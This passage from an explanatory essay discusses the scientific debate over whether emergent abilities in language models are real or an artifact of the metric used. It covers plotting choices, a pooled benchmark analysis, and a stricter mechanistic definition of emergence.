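In their revised survey, Berti and colleagues mostly reject the 2023 argument. They accept that the choice of metric matters, but not that emergent abilities "evaporate". One of their complaints is that Schaeffer and colleagues switched from a linear to a logarithmic accuracy axis when they added test data. A rise from below 10% to nearly 100% looks small on the logarithmic plot, but it is a large change in what the model can do.

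Both plots are accurate. The logarithmic plot better shows the loss on the whole answer, and the linear plot better shows how often a user gets a correct sum.

The survey also describes evidence for gradual change. Sun and Wang (2025) analysed the published scores of 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones, and found no sharp transition on any of the twelve. The curves were continuous, though some dipped as models grew. This helps correct claims based on a few famous models, but it doesn't show that individual model families improve smoothly. If families cross a threshold at different sizes, pooling their scores will blur the threshold, just as averaging staggered digit curves blurs their separate drops.

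Berti and colleagues prefer a standard proposed by Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell in 2025, which doesn't depend on whether scores rise gradually or jump. It counts an ability as emergent if researchers can find a simpler mechanism inside the network that explains the behaviour, and changing that mechanism changes the behaviour. This is stricter than the 2022 definition and gives "emergent" a somewhat different meaning. Small addition models are good candidates for this test because researchers have already identified which attention heads handle carries and shown what goes wrong without them. Most of the 137 abilities on Jason Wei's list have not been tested this way.
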